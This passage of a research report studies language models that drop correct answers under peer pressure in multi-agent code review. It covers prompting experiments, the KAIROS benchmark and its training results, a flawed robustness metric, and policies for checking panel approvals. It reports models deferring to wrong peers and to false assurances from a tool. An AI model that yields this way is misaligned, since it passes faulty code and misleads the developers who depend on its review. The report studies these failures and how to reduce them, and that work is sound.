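| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
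| Encourage the model to trust its own judgement | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Ask it to reflect | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Tell it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Let it reason first, on questions it can work out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Let it reason first, on questions of recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The researchers wrote the fourth instruction to avoid this exchange, and it failed. Their explanation is convincing. A model that has to answer immediately has only its own first answer and the peers' answers to go on. An instruction can make it favour one or the other without helping it judge which is right, so it needs the new evidence it gets from working through the problem.

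That may also explain why Qu and colleagues found that reasoning made their models less willing to accept corrections. Their models were small, and a model that has written out a faulty argument may use it to defend a wrong answer. In the 23-model study, too, reasoning gave no overall advantage on a set of very hard science questions, which the models could rarely work out. The researchers had already seen a pattern in the results when they decided to separate recall questions from questions a model can work out, so the finding needs a new test.

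In code review, a model can often work out the answer by tracing what a program does with a certain input, or by running it. Asking the model to write a test that would fail if the suspected bug were real is therefore more promising than asking it to reconsider. This will help least with faults that the model can't find in the first place.

### Training

Developers can also try to reduce wrong deference through training. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a benchmark called KAIROS that simulates a quiz contest. The target model sees earlier rounds, in which peers agreed with it at varying rates, and then a new question with the peers' answers. Some peers repeat the answer the model gave when alone and others contradict it, so most trials lack the unanimous majority of an Asch experiment.

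They trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from examples that contained the right answer. In reinforcement learning, they tried each question several times, and the training strengthened whatever had led to the better attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of their own mistakes that the models corrected rose by 6.6 percentage points, but the share of right answers they kept fell by 16.3 points. After reinforcement learning, the models still corrected more of their mistakes than before training, and the share of right answers they kept stayed within one point of where it had started. By this standard, reinforcement learning did better than the reflection prompts that Qu and colleagues tested.

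The training version with the highest accuracy rewarded only correct final answers and let the models reason freely. Accuracy averaged 65.6 per cent without peers and 60.7 per cent with them. Song and colleagues call the relative change between these two figures robustness. They write in the abstract that this training made the models less robust, but in the results section they describe robustness as comparable to that of the untrained models.

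This measure can mislead in any case. Suppose a model keeps 80 per cent of its right answers and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones when peers are present. If it gets 50 per cent right alone, the peers raise its accuracy to 55 per cent. If training raises its solo accuracy to 65 per cent without changing how it responds to peers, the peers lower its accuracy to 62.5 per cent. The model looks less robust only because it has more right answers to lose. A developer should therefore report how many right answers the model keeps and how many wrong ones it corrects, before and after training.

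KAIROS also measures a peer's trustworthiness by how often it agreed with the model, not by how often it was right. Qwen2.5 14B kept 54 per cent of its right answers when peers that had always agreed with it argued for a plausible wrong answer, compared with 67.5 per cent when the peers had never agreed with it. In a review pipeline, the peers that agree with a model most often may be copies of it, which miss the same errors. Training should reward a model for trusting peers that have been accurate.

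### Checking approvals separately

A company can also check the reasons given for an approval before the next reviewer reads them. Liu and Gao had a separate call to the model compare each of the tool's claims with the code, and listed the refuted claims for the model that judged the function. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent without lowering it under true notes. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. An instruction to treat the assurances as unverified at first produced a larger gain, 18 points, but this fell to about seven on new functions. A company that tries many prompts should therefore test the best one on faults it has not used before.

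Checking every approval costs money, but checking only close votes misses the faults that everyone approved. In the worked example, the panel with copying approves about one in six of its missed faults unanimously, compared with one in 180 for the independent panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) recommends estimating how likely a panel is to share an error and checking risky approvals against a reliable source.

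*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the effect of different checking policies on a panel of nine reviewers. The reviewers normally err 20 per cent of the time, but in one case in ten they share a flawed source and err much more often. If they err 80 per cent of the time in those cases, checking close votes leaves 7.9 per cent of final verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1 per cent for the same number of random checks. If they err 90 per cent of the time, checking close votes leaves 10 per cent wrong, compared with 9.4 per cent for random checks, because the panel is then nearly unanimous when it is wrong. Choosing the cases where a check would remove the most expected error works best, leaving 6.7 per cent wrong, but requires a good estimate of how often the reviewers fail together. A company without that estimate can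 start by checking a random sample of unanimous approvals.
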